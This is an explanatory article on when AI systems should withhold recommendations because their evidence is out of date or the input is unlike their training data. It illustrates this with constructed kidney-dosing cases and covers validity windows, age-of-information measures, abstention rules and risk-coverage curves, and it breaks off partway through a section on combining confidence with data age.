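# Expiring AI recommendations when their evidence goes stale, and abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

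## Stale evidence and unfamiliar inputs: two reasons to withhold a recommendation

An AI recommendation is an output that a person or another system acts on, such as a drug dose, a route, a diagnosis, or a change to a server's settings. A model can work as intended and still produce a recommendation that nobody should follow, because the facts behind it have changed or because the training data contained nothing like the case at hand. The remedy for both problems is for the system to check the age of the evidence and the familiarity of the case before anyone acts, and to withhold the recommendation if either check fails.

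### One drug, two patients

The patients in this example are constructed; the formulas are real. A hospital system recommends the dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Prescribing such a drug correctly depends on knowing how well the kidneys work, as NIDDK's *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease* explains (NIDDK is the US government's research institute for kidney disease). The usual guide is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A formula converts the creatinine level into an estimated filtration rate, or eGFR, and the system uses the adult one from NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL it reads:

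eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The system recommends the full dose above 50 and a reduced dose at 50 or below. This cut-off is realistic, since *Effects of inpatient creatinine testing frequency on acute kidney injury identification* (Oliveira, Duarte-Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reports 76 drugs in use at one Portuguese hospital whose dose needs adjusting at that level.

The first patient is a 60-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 on Monday, which gives an eGFR of about 86. By Thursday, an infection has damaged his kidneys, and a new test would show a creatinine of 2.5, for an eGFR of about 29. Nobody has repeated the test, so when a doctor asks the system for a dose that day, it uses Monday's result and recommends the full dose.

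The second patient is a boy of nine, 1.30 m tall. A nurse drew his blood an hour ago and his creatinine is 1.2. The adult formula gives about 95, so the system again recommends the full dose. Two formulas made for children, both in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Children, Adolescents, & Young Adults*, give about 41 and 45. Small bodies with little muscle produce less creatinine, so a level that is fairly ordinary in a grown man points to poor filtration in a child. The children's formulas include height for this reason, and the adult formula has no term for it. (Applying the adult cut-off of 50 to a child is a simplification.)

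The man's dose is wrong because his blood test is out of date. Monday's result was accurate on Monday, and the same recommendation would have been sound that afternoon. The boy's result is current, but his dose is wrong because the adult formula doesn't fit him at any time. A new blood test would correct the man's dose, but for the boy it would produce another accurate creatinine level and another wrong dose. Retraining the system on children would help only the boy. The two faults can occur separately, as here, or together, as they would for a child with a three-day-old test.

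The system could print a confidence of 97% beside each dose despite these faults. The man's inputs match those of any healthy 60-year-old, for whom the full dose would be correct, and they don't include the date of the test unless the designers added it. The boy's estimate of 95 is so far above the cut-off that his case looks easy. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this second failure. Developers train most models on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones, and such models can place an input from an unknown category in a known one with high confidence. Language models that look up stored documents before answering can make a similar mistake with old facts. According to *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a model that retrieves both the old and the current version of a fact has no principled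 way to choose between them, so it either declines a question it could have answered or guesses, often giving the old value with full confidence.

Gaps like the one in the man's record are common, at least at the hospital that Oliveira and colleagues studied. Of 17,032 stays longer than 48 hours, 8,075 included a stretch of more than 48 hours without a creatinine test. One standard definition of acute kidney injury requires creatinine to rise within 48 hours, and 728 patients had a large enough rise but did not meet the definition because their tests were too far apart. Doctors had prescribed at least one of the 76 drugs to 640 of them. The gaps created an opportunity for harm, but the amount of harm is unknown because the records do not show whether anyone adjusted those doses.

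### Data age and validity windows

*Data age* is the time since someone observed or last verified the evidence behind an output. The man's evidence is three days old, and the boy's is one hour old. A *validity window* is the period in which people may rely on evidence, or on a recommendation based on it. Database researchers call this a validity interval. Oliveira and colleagues argue that hospital patients should have creatinine tests no more than 48 hours apart. A designer could turn that into a 48-hour window, after which the system would stop recommending doses based on the old result.

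*Revalidation* means checking again that the evidence still holds, here by repeating the blood test, and it restarts the data age. In *event-based invalidation*, a system withdraws a recommendation because it receives information about a relevant change, whatever the age of the data. If the man's urine output had collapsed on Tuesday, his Monday result would no longer have been reliable evidence, even though it was less than 48 hours old.

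Data age is counted from the time of the observation, so even data with a low age can misrepresent a patient's current state if the observation lags behind what it measures. Creatinine, for example, takes time to build up after the kidneys fail. *Model‐Derived Iopamidol Clearance and Creatinine‐Based Kidney Function Estimates After Trauma* cites a modelling estimate that the level may need 12 to 72 hours to reach the thresholds for acute injury. The man's true filtration on Thursday could therefore be lower than 29, even if the sample was drawn that minute.

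A reader given only a date has to work out whether the evidence still applies, while a validity window states when it stops applying. This difference seems to matter a good deal for language models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that dates alone changed little, but that large models responded almost perfectly to an explicit statement of when the evidence stopped applying.

### What counts as unfamiliar

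A model's *training distribution* is the population of cases its training data came from, including how often each kind of case occurs. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which developers trained or validated the model. OOD inputs range from near-OOD, which still resemble that data, to far-OOD, which do not. For a classifier trained on images of cats and dogs, a photo of a fox is near-OOD and a page of handwriting is far-OOD.

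An input can be unfamiliar because its correct class is missing from the model's list of possible answers. Researchers call this semantic shift. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a diagnostic system that encounters a disease absent from its training data. An input can also belong to a familiar class but appear in new conditions, which researchers call covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In their notation, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same.

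New classes and new conditions call for different responses. A classifier cannot be right about a class it was never trained on, so it should not answer. It might well be right about a familiar class in new conditions, and developers generally want it to handle those inputs. Many researchers therefore build detectors for new classes only. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, treats every input from a known class as in-distribution, however odd the lighting or style. However, Yang, Zhou and Liu observe in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the literature has no consensus on such changes in conditions, known as covariate shift.

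The dose example is one of the disputed cases. The possible answers for the boy are the same as for any adult, full dose or reduced dose, so there is no new class for a detector built to the narrow definition to flag. Yang and colleagues allow for such cases in their 2021 survey. They write that in high-risk uses such as medical image classification, developers expect a model to be very conservative and to reject anything that deviates from the training data. The broader definition is safer for recommendations that people act on, but it leads to more refusals.

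An input can also be unfamiliar to the model while still falling within its intended use. Engineers of autonomous vehicles write down an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which they claim the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, but the model may fail just as badly on a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, if only a few training images showed it. A written limit can catch the Chinese sign, and it would catch the boy too, since NIDDK states that the adult formula is for ages 18 and over. For gaps that nobody thought to write down, the system needs a detector that compares each input with the training data.

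### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means declining to answer or act on an input. The idea is much older than the current detectors; Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, trace one line of it to work from 1970. They describe a system that abstains as a pair: a predictor f, and a selection function g that equals 1 when the system gives its answer and 0 when it withholds it. Two quantities describe how such a system performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which it does not abstain, and *selective risk* is the error rate on the inputs it does answer:

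coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(X)] ÷ coverage

Here E is the average over all inputs X, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a system would recommend the wrong dose for 50 of 1,000 patients and it answers for everyone, coverage is 100% and the risk is 5%. If it abstains on 100 patients, including 32 of those 50, it makes 18 errors in 900 answers, so coverage falls to 90% and selective risk to 2%. The other 68 patients it abstains on would have had a correct recommendation and now get none. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong dose is compared with a missing recommendation, and rules for abstaining start from that comparison.

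Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish two grounds for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the case lies close to the boundary between two answers, like a patient with an eGFR of 51. In novelty rejection, the case lies far from the training data. Van der Plas, Meert and Davis, in *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, built a novelty check that withholds a sleep-stage reading when a recording deviates substantially from the training set. Ruggieri and Pugnana also cite a 2023 application of the same technique that refused predictions for patients younger than those in the training data, which is almost exactly the boy's situation. Neither ground applies to the man with the old test, because his recorded eGFR of 86 is far from the cut-off and typical of the patients such a system would have trained on. A system with both kinds of rejection can still recommend the full dose for him,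 so it needs a separate check on the age of the test.

When the system abstains, it needs a *fallback*, which is what it does in place of its normal action. For example, a vehicle slows and stops, a dosing system shows the last human-approved prescription, or a simpler model with wider limits takes over. A bad fallback can undo the benefit of abstaining, as when the last approved prescription is itself the full dose.

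### From evidence to action

Put together, the pieces form a pipeline:

1. People or sensors gather evidence, and the system records when they did so.
2. The model produces an output, and the system attaches the data age and the validity window.
3. An age check compares the two.
4. A familiarity check compares the case with the data on which developers trained and validated the model.
5. If both checks pass, someone acts on the recommendation. Otherwise the system triggers revalidation, asks a person or falls back.

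The order of the middle steps varies, and some systems screen the input before the model runs. The age check also has to account for the *execution gap*, the time between the decision and the injection, because a result that is valid when the doctor signs the order may have expired by the time the nurse arrives.

In this pipeline, the boy passes the age check but fails the familiarity check, so the case goes to a paediatric pharmacist. Switching automatically to a children's formula would help but would not solve the problem. FDA's *Improving Dose Selection In Children through Better Estimates of Renal Function* reports that for four drugs, the standard bedside formula overestimated clearance in about 90% of the young patients studied.

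The man's Monday result fails the age check, so the system asks for a new test, which comes back at 2.5. The evidence is now fresh, but his case has become a different kind. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* warns against using these formulas in acute kidney injury, because they assume that creatinine is stable, and his is climbing. If the system simply recalculated and printed a dose for an eGFR of 29, it would correct the stale evidence but apply the formula to a case it doesn't fit. The system has to run both checks again on the new evidence, and it should refer his case to a person too.

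Designers must also decide what happens when a check cannot run, for example because the laboratory record has lost its timestamp. The system can *fail closed*, withholding the action, or *fail open*, proceeding anyway. Failing closed is the cautious choice only when waiting does little harm, and a patient with a severe infection may not be able to wait for an antibiotic. Hodge and colleagues put such decisions in a plan made before deployment, which sets out the immediate response to each alert, how staff assess it and how they fix the cause.

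### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such checks work. Theoretical results depend on assumptions, for instance about how quickly facts go out of date, that a particular hospital may or may not meet. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with known answers, allow a fair ranking of detectors, but only on the inputs the researchers chose. In experiments with language models and agents, researchers can isolate a cause by changing only the date on a document and counting the answers that change, although the documents are often artificial. Trials with robots and vehicles include delay, momentum and faulty sensors, usually over few runs and in a narrow range of conditions. Studies of human users can test whether doctors heed an expiry label or click past it, but the participants may behave differently on a real ward. Observation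 of deployed models shows how often inputs and error rates change in ordinary use, including the slow drift of whole data streams, but it seldom identifies the cause. A case report can prove that a failure is possible and trace the steps that led to it, but it can't show how often the same steps end harmlessly.

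## How long evidence stays valid: the theory of data age

Much of the theory of data age comes from industrial control. A controller that cools a chemical reactor acts on a stored temperature reading, but the actual temperature can change as soon as the sensor has reported it. Database engineers responded by storing a validity window with every reading. Later researchers studied how to measure the age that causes harm, and what happens between a decision and the resulting action.

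### Windows for one reading and for several

A real-time database holds readings from a changing environment and serves programs that must act on them by a deadline. The standard model of its contents dates from 1993, when Ramamritham, in *Real-Time Databases*, represented each data item d as a triple:

d = (value, avi, timestamp)

The timestamp is the time of the observation. The *absolute validity interval*, avi, is the validity window of that single reading. An item is *absolutely consistent* while its data age is within that window:

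current time − timestamp ≤ avi

Programs often combine readings, and two readings can each be recent enough while describing different moments. Stankovic and Son give the example of a decision about a chemical process that uses temperature and pressure. Unless the two values are close together in time, they write, the computation will probably make no sense. Ramamritham therefore gives each set R of items that feed one calculation a *relative validity interval*, rvi. The set is *relatively consistent* if every pair of items d and d′ in it satisfies:

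|timestamp of d − timestamp of d′| ≤ rvi

Ramamritham illustrates both tests with a temperature and a pressure, and the example here follows the same pattern with invented numbers. Temperature readings are valid for 10 seconds and pressure readings for 20, the relative interval is 4 seconds, and the current time is second 200. If the temperature was read at second 192 and the pressure at second 195, they are 8 and 5 seconds old and 3 seconds apart, so they pass both tests. If the pressure was read at second 185 instead, it is 15 seconds old and still within its 20-second limit, but it is 7 seconds apart from the temperature, so the program should not combine the two.

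If the relative test were enforced at all times, the pressure sensor would have to report almost as often as the temperature sensor, and its longer window would have no benefit. Ramamritham therefore applies the relative test only when a program derives something from the set.

The length of a window depends on the decision as well as on the data. *Temporal Consistency Maintenance for Real-Time Update Transactions* (2008) gives the example of a vehicle's position, which can have a window of 10 seconds if the changes possible in that time would not affect any navigation decision. A collision-avoidance system would presumably need a much shorter window for the same position.

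The right window length can also change while the system runs. Researchers at Linköping University describe an engine whose temperature rises quickly after a cold start and then settles. A fixed window has to be short enough for the fastest phase, so the system samples far too often after that. They propose a *dynamic validity interval*, which lengthens the window, up to a limit, when the value is changing slowly. The man with the failing kidneys needed his window shortened, because 48 hours may be reasonable for a stable patient but is too long once an infection has set in.

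### Dating what a system derives

A recommendation is derived data, and the easy way to date it is by the time of calculation. *Temporal and Real-Time Databases* (Ozsoyoglu and Snodgrass, 1995) reports that real-time databases generally did this. Under that rule, a dose calculated this morning from last week's blood test looks only a few hours old. Ramamritham mentions the alternative of giving a derived item the timestamp of its oldest input, though he expects the best rule to vary with the application.

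The oldest input is not always the one that expires first. Suppose a dose depends on a body weight from ten days ago, with a 30-day window, and a creatinine level from yesterday, with a 48-hour window. The weight is older, but the creatinine will expire tomorrow and the weight in about three weeks. The Linköping researchers describe a rule that deals with this, under which a derived item is valid until any of its inputs stops being valid:

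valid until = the earliest (timestamp + avi) among the inputs

A system can usefully keep both results, showing the oldest date to the reader and using the earliest expiry for the automatic check.

### When the analysis outlasts the window

Kang (2024), in *Limitations of Validity Intervals in Data Freshness Management*, argues that fixed validity intervals can stop a system from producing any output. Under the usual definition, an item O is fresh at time t if t ≤ u(O) + VI(O), where u(O) is the time of its last update and VI(O) is its validity interval. If the interval ends while a program is still analysing the item, the program fetches a new value and starts again. In an example with invented numbers, a camera image has a validity interval of 100 milliseconds but takes 40 milliseconds to fetch and 80 to analyse. Every attempt takes 120 milliseconds, so the program restarts forever, even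 if nothing else is running on the machine.

Kang proposes a new definition of freshness that includes a test of feasibility. For every item a program analyses, the window must be at least as long as the retrieval time R(O) plus the analysis time A(O):

VI(O) ≥ R(O) + A(O)

Older controllers met this condition without anyone checking it, because comparing a local sensor with a threshold took almost no time. Detecting objects in video with a neural network takes much longer, and the time varies. The arithmetic in Kang's paper is hard to dispute, but the paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such loops occur in practice.

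One of Kang's remedies is to let a program finish with the version of the data that was fresh when the program read it. This ends the loop, but the result may appear after its data has expired. Although that may be harmless for a traffic statistic, it is a poor tradeoff for a drug dose, because what matters is how old the data is when the drug is injected.

### Age of information and age of incorrect information

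Network researchers treat freshness as a quantity to measure and minimise. *The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age at a monitor, meaning whatever receives the updates, as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the timestamp of the newest update the monitor has received. Averaging Δ(t) over time gives the *age of information*. The age grows by one second per second until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit.

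Because data age includes time in transit, sending updates more often can increase it. If a sensor sends ten messages a second over a link that carries eight, a queue builds up and each message waits longer than the one before. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that sending updates less often can then keep the monitor more current, although sending too few leaves it out of date.

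For some quantities, the expected error can be calculated from the age of the data. If a value wanders at random with a variance of α per unit of time, the best estimate of its present value is the last one received, and the expected squared error is α × Δ, where Δ is the age of that last value. For many other quantities, age is a poor guide to error. A blood group recorded 20 years ago, for example, is still correct.

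The *age of incorrect information* counts only the age that matters, which is time spent holding a wrong value. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) writes it as a product:

Δ_AoII(t) = f(t) × g(X(t), X̂(t))

Here X(t) is the true state, X̂(t) is the monitor's estimate, and g is a penalty for the mismatch between them, which is zero when the estimate is correct. The factor f(t) grows with the time since the estimate was last correct. Designers can choose both functions to suit the task. For example, g can be zero for small mismatches, and f can stay at zero until an error has lasted longer than the system can tolerate.

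Suppose the man's blood test was at 9:00 on Monday, and his kidneys crossed the threshold for a reduced dose at 21:00 on Tuesday. At 9:00 on Thursday, the age of information is 72 hours. If f is elapsed time and g is 1 when the dose category is wrong, the age of incorrect information is 36 hours. If his kidneys had stayed healthy, the age of information would still be 72 hours, but the age of incorrect information would be zero.

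Other measures follow the same idea. The 2020 survey describes work on web caches in which a copy starts to age only once the original page has changed. *Age of Changed Information* (2021) lists another, the age of synchronization, which is how long the receiver has been out of sync with the process it monitors.

All of these measures depend on the true state, which a system with only a three-day-old blood test doesn't have. Designers can use them to compare update policies in a simulation or to analyse records afterwards. For a live check, the system needs a measure it can compute from the clock, which requires an assumption about how quickly facts change.

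### From a hazard rate to a window

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate λ. Let S(τ) be the probability that a fact still holds at a time τ after someone verified it. A fact that has lasted until τ stops being true in the next short moment dτ with probability λdτ, so

dS/dτ = −λS, with S(0) = 1

and therefore

S(τ) = exp(−λτ)

If a recommendation requires the fact to hold with probability at least p, then exp(−λτ) ≥ p, and the longest acceptable age is

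τ = −ln(p) ÷ λ

The value of p comes from comparing the harm of acting on a false fact with the harm of withholding a recommendation.

If a fact has a hazard rate of 0.1 a day and the required probability is 0.95, the window is −ln(0.95)/0.1, which is about 0.513 days, or 12.3 hours. That is about a twentieth of the fact's average lifetime of ten days, so people who base the window on how long a fact usually lasts will make it much too long.

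If a recommendation needs three such facts and they change independently, their probabilities multiply, so their rates add up to 0.3 a day and the window shrinks to about 4.1 hours.

| Required probability | One fact, λ = 0.1 a day | Three independent facts, λ = 0.1 a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.4 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 0.95 | 12.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 0.90 | 25.3 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 0.80 | 53.6 hours | 17.9 hours |

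Real facts often change together because they share causes. If all three always changed at the same moment, the window would be 12.3 hours, the same as for one fact. Whatever the dependence, the chance that at least one has changed can't exceed the sum of the three separate chances, so the window is never shorter than about 4.0 hours. Assuming independence is therefore close to the most cautious choice.

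The formula also exposes a weakness in the database rule for derived data. Suppose each of three independent inputs has its own 95% window and each is just about to expire. The rule passes the recommendation, but the probability that all three facts still hold is 0.95³, or about 0.86. A system that wants 95% for the whole recommendation has to share one budget among the inputs. With rates λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and ages τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, the condition is

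λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃ ≤ −ln(p)

The budget shows that the input to recheck is the one with the largest product of rate and age, which may be a fairly new reading of something volatile.

### The freshness ceiling

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, apply the same formula to AI agents whose decisions take effect later. In their example, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 to find a restaurant for 20:30, and the assistant picks the best one within walking distance. At 18:40, the grid operator announces work at a substation from 19:50 that will cut power to the restaurant's district. No search at 13:05 could have found this notice, because it did not exist yet.

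The theory uses six timestamps:

- t_w, when someone writes the evidence
- t_v, when someone last verifies it
- t_d, when the model decides
- t_r, the last moment at which anyone can revise the decision
- t_a, when someone carries the decision out
- t_e, when the outcome becomes known

Verification comes no later than the decision, and t_d < t_r ≤ t_a ≤ t_e. The age of the evidence at the time of action then splits into two parts:

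t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d)

The part before the decision is the freshness gap, which better retrieval can shrink. The part after it is the execution gap, which the task sets. The *freshness ceiling* is the claim that, for a fact with a constant hazard rate λ, the probability that it still holds at the time of action is at most

exp(−λ × (t_a − t_d))

no matter how fresh the evidence was at the decision.

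The proof is short. Let T be the time from the last verification until the fact next changes. A constant hazard rate means that the probability of T exceeding any τ is exp(−λτ). The fact holds at the time of action if T is greater than t_a − t_v, and splitting that age into its two parts gives

P(fact holds at t_a) = exp(−λ(t_d − t_v)) × exp(−λ(t_a − t_d))

The freshness gap cannot be negative, so the left-hand factor is at most 1, and the product is at most the right-hand factor. The product equals the right-hand factor only if someone verified the fact at the moment of the decision. The same argument holds for several independent facts, with the sum of their rates in place of λ.

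If the earlier example has an execution gap of six hours, the ceiling for one fact at 0.1 a day is exp(−0.025), or about 0.975. The evidence can then meet a 95% requirement if it is no more than about 6.3 hours old at the decision (the 12.3-hour window minus the gap). For three facts, the ceiling is exp(−0.075), or about 0.928, so even evidence verified at the moment of the decision cannot meet the requirement. The designer has to shorten the gap to 4.1 hours or less, accept a lower probability, or arrange for new information to arrive after the decision.

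New information helps only if it arrives before the revision deadline, t_r. If someone rechecks all three facts at a deadline one hour before the action, the probability that they hold at the time of the action rises to about 0.988. Rechecking can't raise it further with this deadline, because the facts may still change in the final hour, when nobody can revise the decision.

The ceiling applies to the evidence, and a recommendation can still be correct after the evidence has changed. If the man's eGFR had fallen from 86 to 70, the number on file would have been wrong, but the full dose would still have been correct. The proof also counts a fact as lost once it changes, even if it later changes back. If a road closes at a rate of 0.1 a day and reopens at a rate of 1 a day, then ten days after someone saw it open, exp(−λτ) is about 0.37, but the probability that the road is open is about 0.91.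 For facts that can change back, the formula gives the probability that the fact has not changed at any point since it was observed, so the "ceiling" can be lower than the true probability that the fact holds. In the road example, the difference is small over a gap of a few hours.

### When the rate varies or nobody knows it

Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts change in bursts, whereas their theorem assumes a constant rate. If the rate depends on the time of day in a known way, the theorem is easy to adapt. The exponent becomes the total hazard accumulated since verification, and the ceiling becomes the total hazard accumulated over the execution gap.

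The windows can change a great deal, though. Suppose a fact with an average rate of 0.1 a day changes only in office hours, from 9:00 to 17:00, when its rate is three times the average. At a required probability of 0.95, evidence verified at 9:00 lasts 4.1 hours, while evidence verified at 17:00 lasts about 20 hours, until around 13:00 the next day. Assuming a constant rate gives 12.3 hours for both, which is too long for the first and too short for the second. Some changes follow a timetable, such as a shop's closing time or the end of a contract, and evidence about these should carry the known end time instead of a rate.

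A single average rate also hides differences between cases. If half the patients on a ward are unstable, with a rate of 0.19 a day, and the other half are stable, with a rate of 0.01, the average is 0.1. After 12.3 hours, about 95% of all the stored results would still hold, which meets the designer's target. But the figure would be more than 99% for the stable patients and only 91% for the unstable ones, who most need new tests.

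The rate is also hard to estimate. A fact that changes at a rate of 0.1 a day has about a 5% chance of going 30 days without changing. So 30 days of continuous observation without a change shows only that the rate is at most about 0.1 a day, at the usual 95% confidence level, which supports a window of about half a day (12.3 hours). Occasional checks are worse, because they miss any fact that changes and changes back between checks. If the true rate is double the estimate, the correct window is half as long, and a designer who keeps the 12.3-hour window has a 0.90 probability that the fact is unchanged at the end of it, instead of the target 0.95.

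Even a correct validity window only limits the probability that a stored value is wrong. Ozsoyoglu and Snodgrass point out that a recent value may be wrong because reality changed just after the system recorded it.

### Attaching an expiry to an output

To give an output an expiry date, the system must first record the right time. Research on temporal databases, which store how facts change over time, distinguishes *valid time*, when a fact was true in the world, from *transaction time*, when the database held it. Suppose a laboratory takes the man's blood at 8:00 on Monday and a clerk enters the result at 15:00 on Tuesday. The valid time of the measurement is Monday morning. A system that counts from the transaction time would treat the result as 31 hours younger than it is, so a 48-hour window would last 79 hours.

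Storing both times lets an investigator establish what the record contained when the system recommended a dose, even if someone has corrected it since. A database that does this is called *bitemporal*. Ozsoyoglu and Snodgrass also describe summary tables that keep the original transaction time of each copied fact. Without it, a nightly copy makes every fact look less than a day old.

With the dates in place, the system can carry them through to the output:

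1. Record when someone observed or last verified each source, and give each source a validity window.
2. At each derivation, keep the date of the oldest input and the earliest expiry, or add up rate times age if the rates are known.
3. Attach a valid-until time to the recommendation, along with a list of what it depends on.
4. Compare the valid-until time with the clock at the moment of use.

In the last step, the system should compare the valid-until time with the planned time of action when it issues the recommendation. Say it calculates a dose at 20:00 on Tuesday from the Monday blood test, under a 48-hour window. The dose is valid until 8:00 on Wednesday, so a check against the current time passes with 12 hours to spare. But if the nurse is due to give the injection at 9:00 on Wednesday, the dose will have expired by then. The system should check again when the nurse opens the order,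 since injections run late.

### Fixed lifetimes, revalidation and event-based invalidation

The simplest policy is a fixed lifetime, which needs only a clock and no connection to the source. It discards some facts that are still true and keeps others that have become false. If facts change at a rate of 0.1 a day and the lifetime is 12.3 hours, 19 out of 20 facts are still true when they expire, so most of the replacement work is unnecessary. But a fact that changes five minutes after verification stays in use for another 12 hours. Kang similarly criticizes databases that refresh on a fixed schedule even when the value has barely changed and no program is reading it.

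Revalidation can take much less work than starting again. In one scheme the Linköping researchers describe, the system takes a new sensor reading and compares it with the one it used earlier. If the difference is below a threshold, everything derived from the old reading remains valid. If the man's repeat creatinine were 1.05, for example, his recommendation would remain valid and get a new date. However, a system that revalidates only on demand takes longer to reach a decision because it has to run the check first, and it must be able to reach the source.

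Event-based invalidation responds to changes in the data. Gustafsson and Hansson, in *Real-Time Databases for Engine Control in Automobiles*, arrange the data in an engine controller as a graph in which each item points to the items it is derived from. When an input moves outside its permitted bound, the system marks everything derived from it as possibly changed, but recalculates nothing until a program asks for one of those items. It then traces the graph back and schedules the necessary updates, with the marked items first. Kao, Lam and colleagues describe databases that immediately recalculate summaries when the basic data behind them changes.

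This method can extend a window considerably. If the system immediately receives notice of 90% of changes, and the misses are random, only the unreported changes remain a danger. The effective rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 a day, and the 95% window grows from 12.3 hours to about 123. The method also gets around the freshness ceiling, because a notice can arrive during the execution gap. The three-fact recommendation with a six-hour gap, which fell short even with fresh data, would reach a probability of about 0.99.

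However, the misses are unlikely to be random. The notice about the substation does not mention the restaurant, so a system that searches for the restaurant's name will miss every notice of that kind. Merimi and colleagues therefore store each decision with the things it depends on. A lack of notices can also mean either that nothing has changed or that the connection is broken, so a system that relies on notices still needs a fixed lifetime as a backup, and preferably a regular signal that the connection is working.

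### Failing open and failing closed in web caches

Web caches combine a lifetime with revalidation, and they make explicit the choice between failing open and failing closed. A cache keeps copies of web pages to avoid fetching them from the original server each time. Under HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, the server can attach an instruction such as *max-age=43200*, which sets how long the copy stays fresh in seconds, here 12 hours. After that, the cache normally checks with the server whether the page has changed. If it hasn't, the server returns a short "not modified" reply, and the cache renews the copy's lifetime without downloading the page again.

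The server may be unreachable when the cache tries to check whether its copy is still current. The instruction *must-revalidate* requires the cache to return an error instead of the expired copy, which is called failing closed. The instruction *stale-if-error=86400* lets it serve the expired copy for up to another 24 hours if the server is failing, which is failing open with a time limit. For a fact with a hazard rate of 0.1 a day, the probability that the copy is still correct is about 0.95 after the first 12 hours and about 0.86 after the full 36. For a page of football results, most readers would prefer the old copy to an error message.

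HTTP counts a response's age from when the server generated or last validated it, so this age, like transaction time, doesn't show how old the underlying information is. A page that a server built one second ago from last year's price list has an HTTP age of one second.

The figure of 0.86 also assumes that servers fail independently of the facts they report. In the restaurant example, the power cut that closes the restaurant could also take down its booking server. A cache that fails open would then keep showing a free table at 20:30 after the restaurant had closed.

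## When abstaining is the right choice: decision rules and their limits

The required probability in the formulas for validity windows depends on how the harm of a wrong recommendation compares with the harm of giving none. In 1970, Chow worked out how to make this comparison for classifiers. His rule is optimal if the probabilities it uses are correct, and much of the later research concerns what to do when they are not.

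### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p. Answering is no worse than abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the rule is:

answer if p ≥ 1 − c, otherwise abstain

If a hospital considers a wrong dose 20 times as harmful as a missing recommendation, then c, the harm of abstaining relative to that of a wrong answer, is 0.05, and the system should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. c depends on what happens after the system abstains. It is low when a pharmacist is on duty and higher at night, when nobody else can work out the dose. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system with c at 0.5 or above would never abstain.

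Some errors are worse than others. The general rule in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) is to calculate the expected loss of each possible answer and abstain if the lowest is greater than a threshold c. Suppose giving the full dose to a patient who needs the reduced one has a loss of 1, the opposite mistake has a loss of 0.2, and c is 0.05. For a patient with a 90% chance of needing the full dose, the expected loss is 0.1 for recommending the full dose and 0.18 for the reduced dose, so the system should abstain. For a patient with a 20% chance of needing the full dose, the reduced dose has an expected loss of 0.04, so the system should recommend it. With these losses, the system should recommend the full dose only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right, and the reduced dose only if it has at least a 75% chance.

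### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

A hospital may find it hard to put a price on abstaining and easier to state an acceptable error rate. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two ways to set the problem up without a price. The designer can fix a limit on selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk. In both cases, the designer chooses a confidence threshold as follows:

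1. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in training, because a model's confidence on its own training data can be misleadingly high.
2. Run the model on them, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
3. For every possible threshold, calculate the coverage and the selective risk.
4. Pick the threshold that gives the best result within the limit.

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for all the thresholds. The table shows five points on an invented curve for 1,000 held-out patients. The last column is the highest true error rate consistent with the observed errors at 95% confidence.

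| Coverage | Answers | Errors | Selective risk | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

If the limit on selective risk is 1%, the observed error rates allow 80% coverage. But eight errors in 800 answers could easily come from a system with a true rate of 1.5%. A designer who wants to be 95% confident of staying below 1% must accept 50% coverage or collect more cases. Even a system that makes no errors needs 299 answers to demonstrate a rate below 1% at that confidence. A designer who tries many thresholds on the same cases is also more likely to choose one that did well by luck, and so needs either a stricter limit or a fresh set of cases to confirm the choice.

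A limit on selective risk is weaker than Chow's rule, because it applies only to the average error rate across the cases the system answers. Suppose a system answers for 1,000 patients and has a 99% chance of being right for 900 of them, but only 60% for the other 100. It will make about 49 errors, a rate of 4.9%, which is within a limit of 5%. Chow's rule with c at 0.05 would abstain on those 100 patients.

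### Combining confidence with age

Suppose a recommended dose is 97% likely to be right if the blood test still reflects the patient's condition, and the test is 96% likely to do so. Both numbers pass a 95% requirement. The probability that the test still holds and the dose is right is

0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.931

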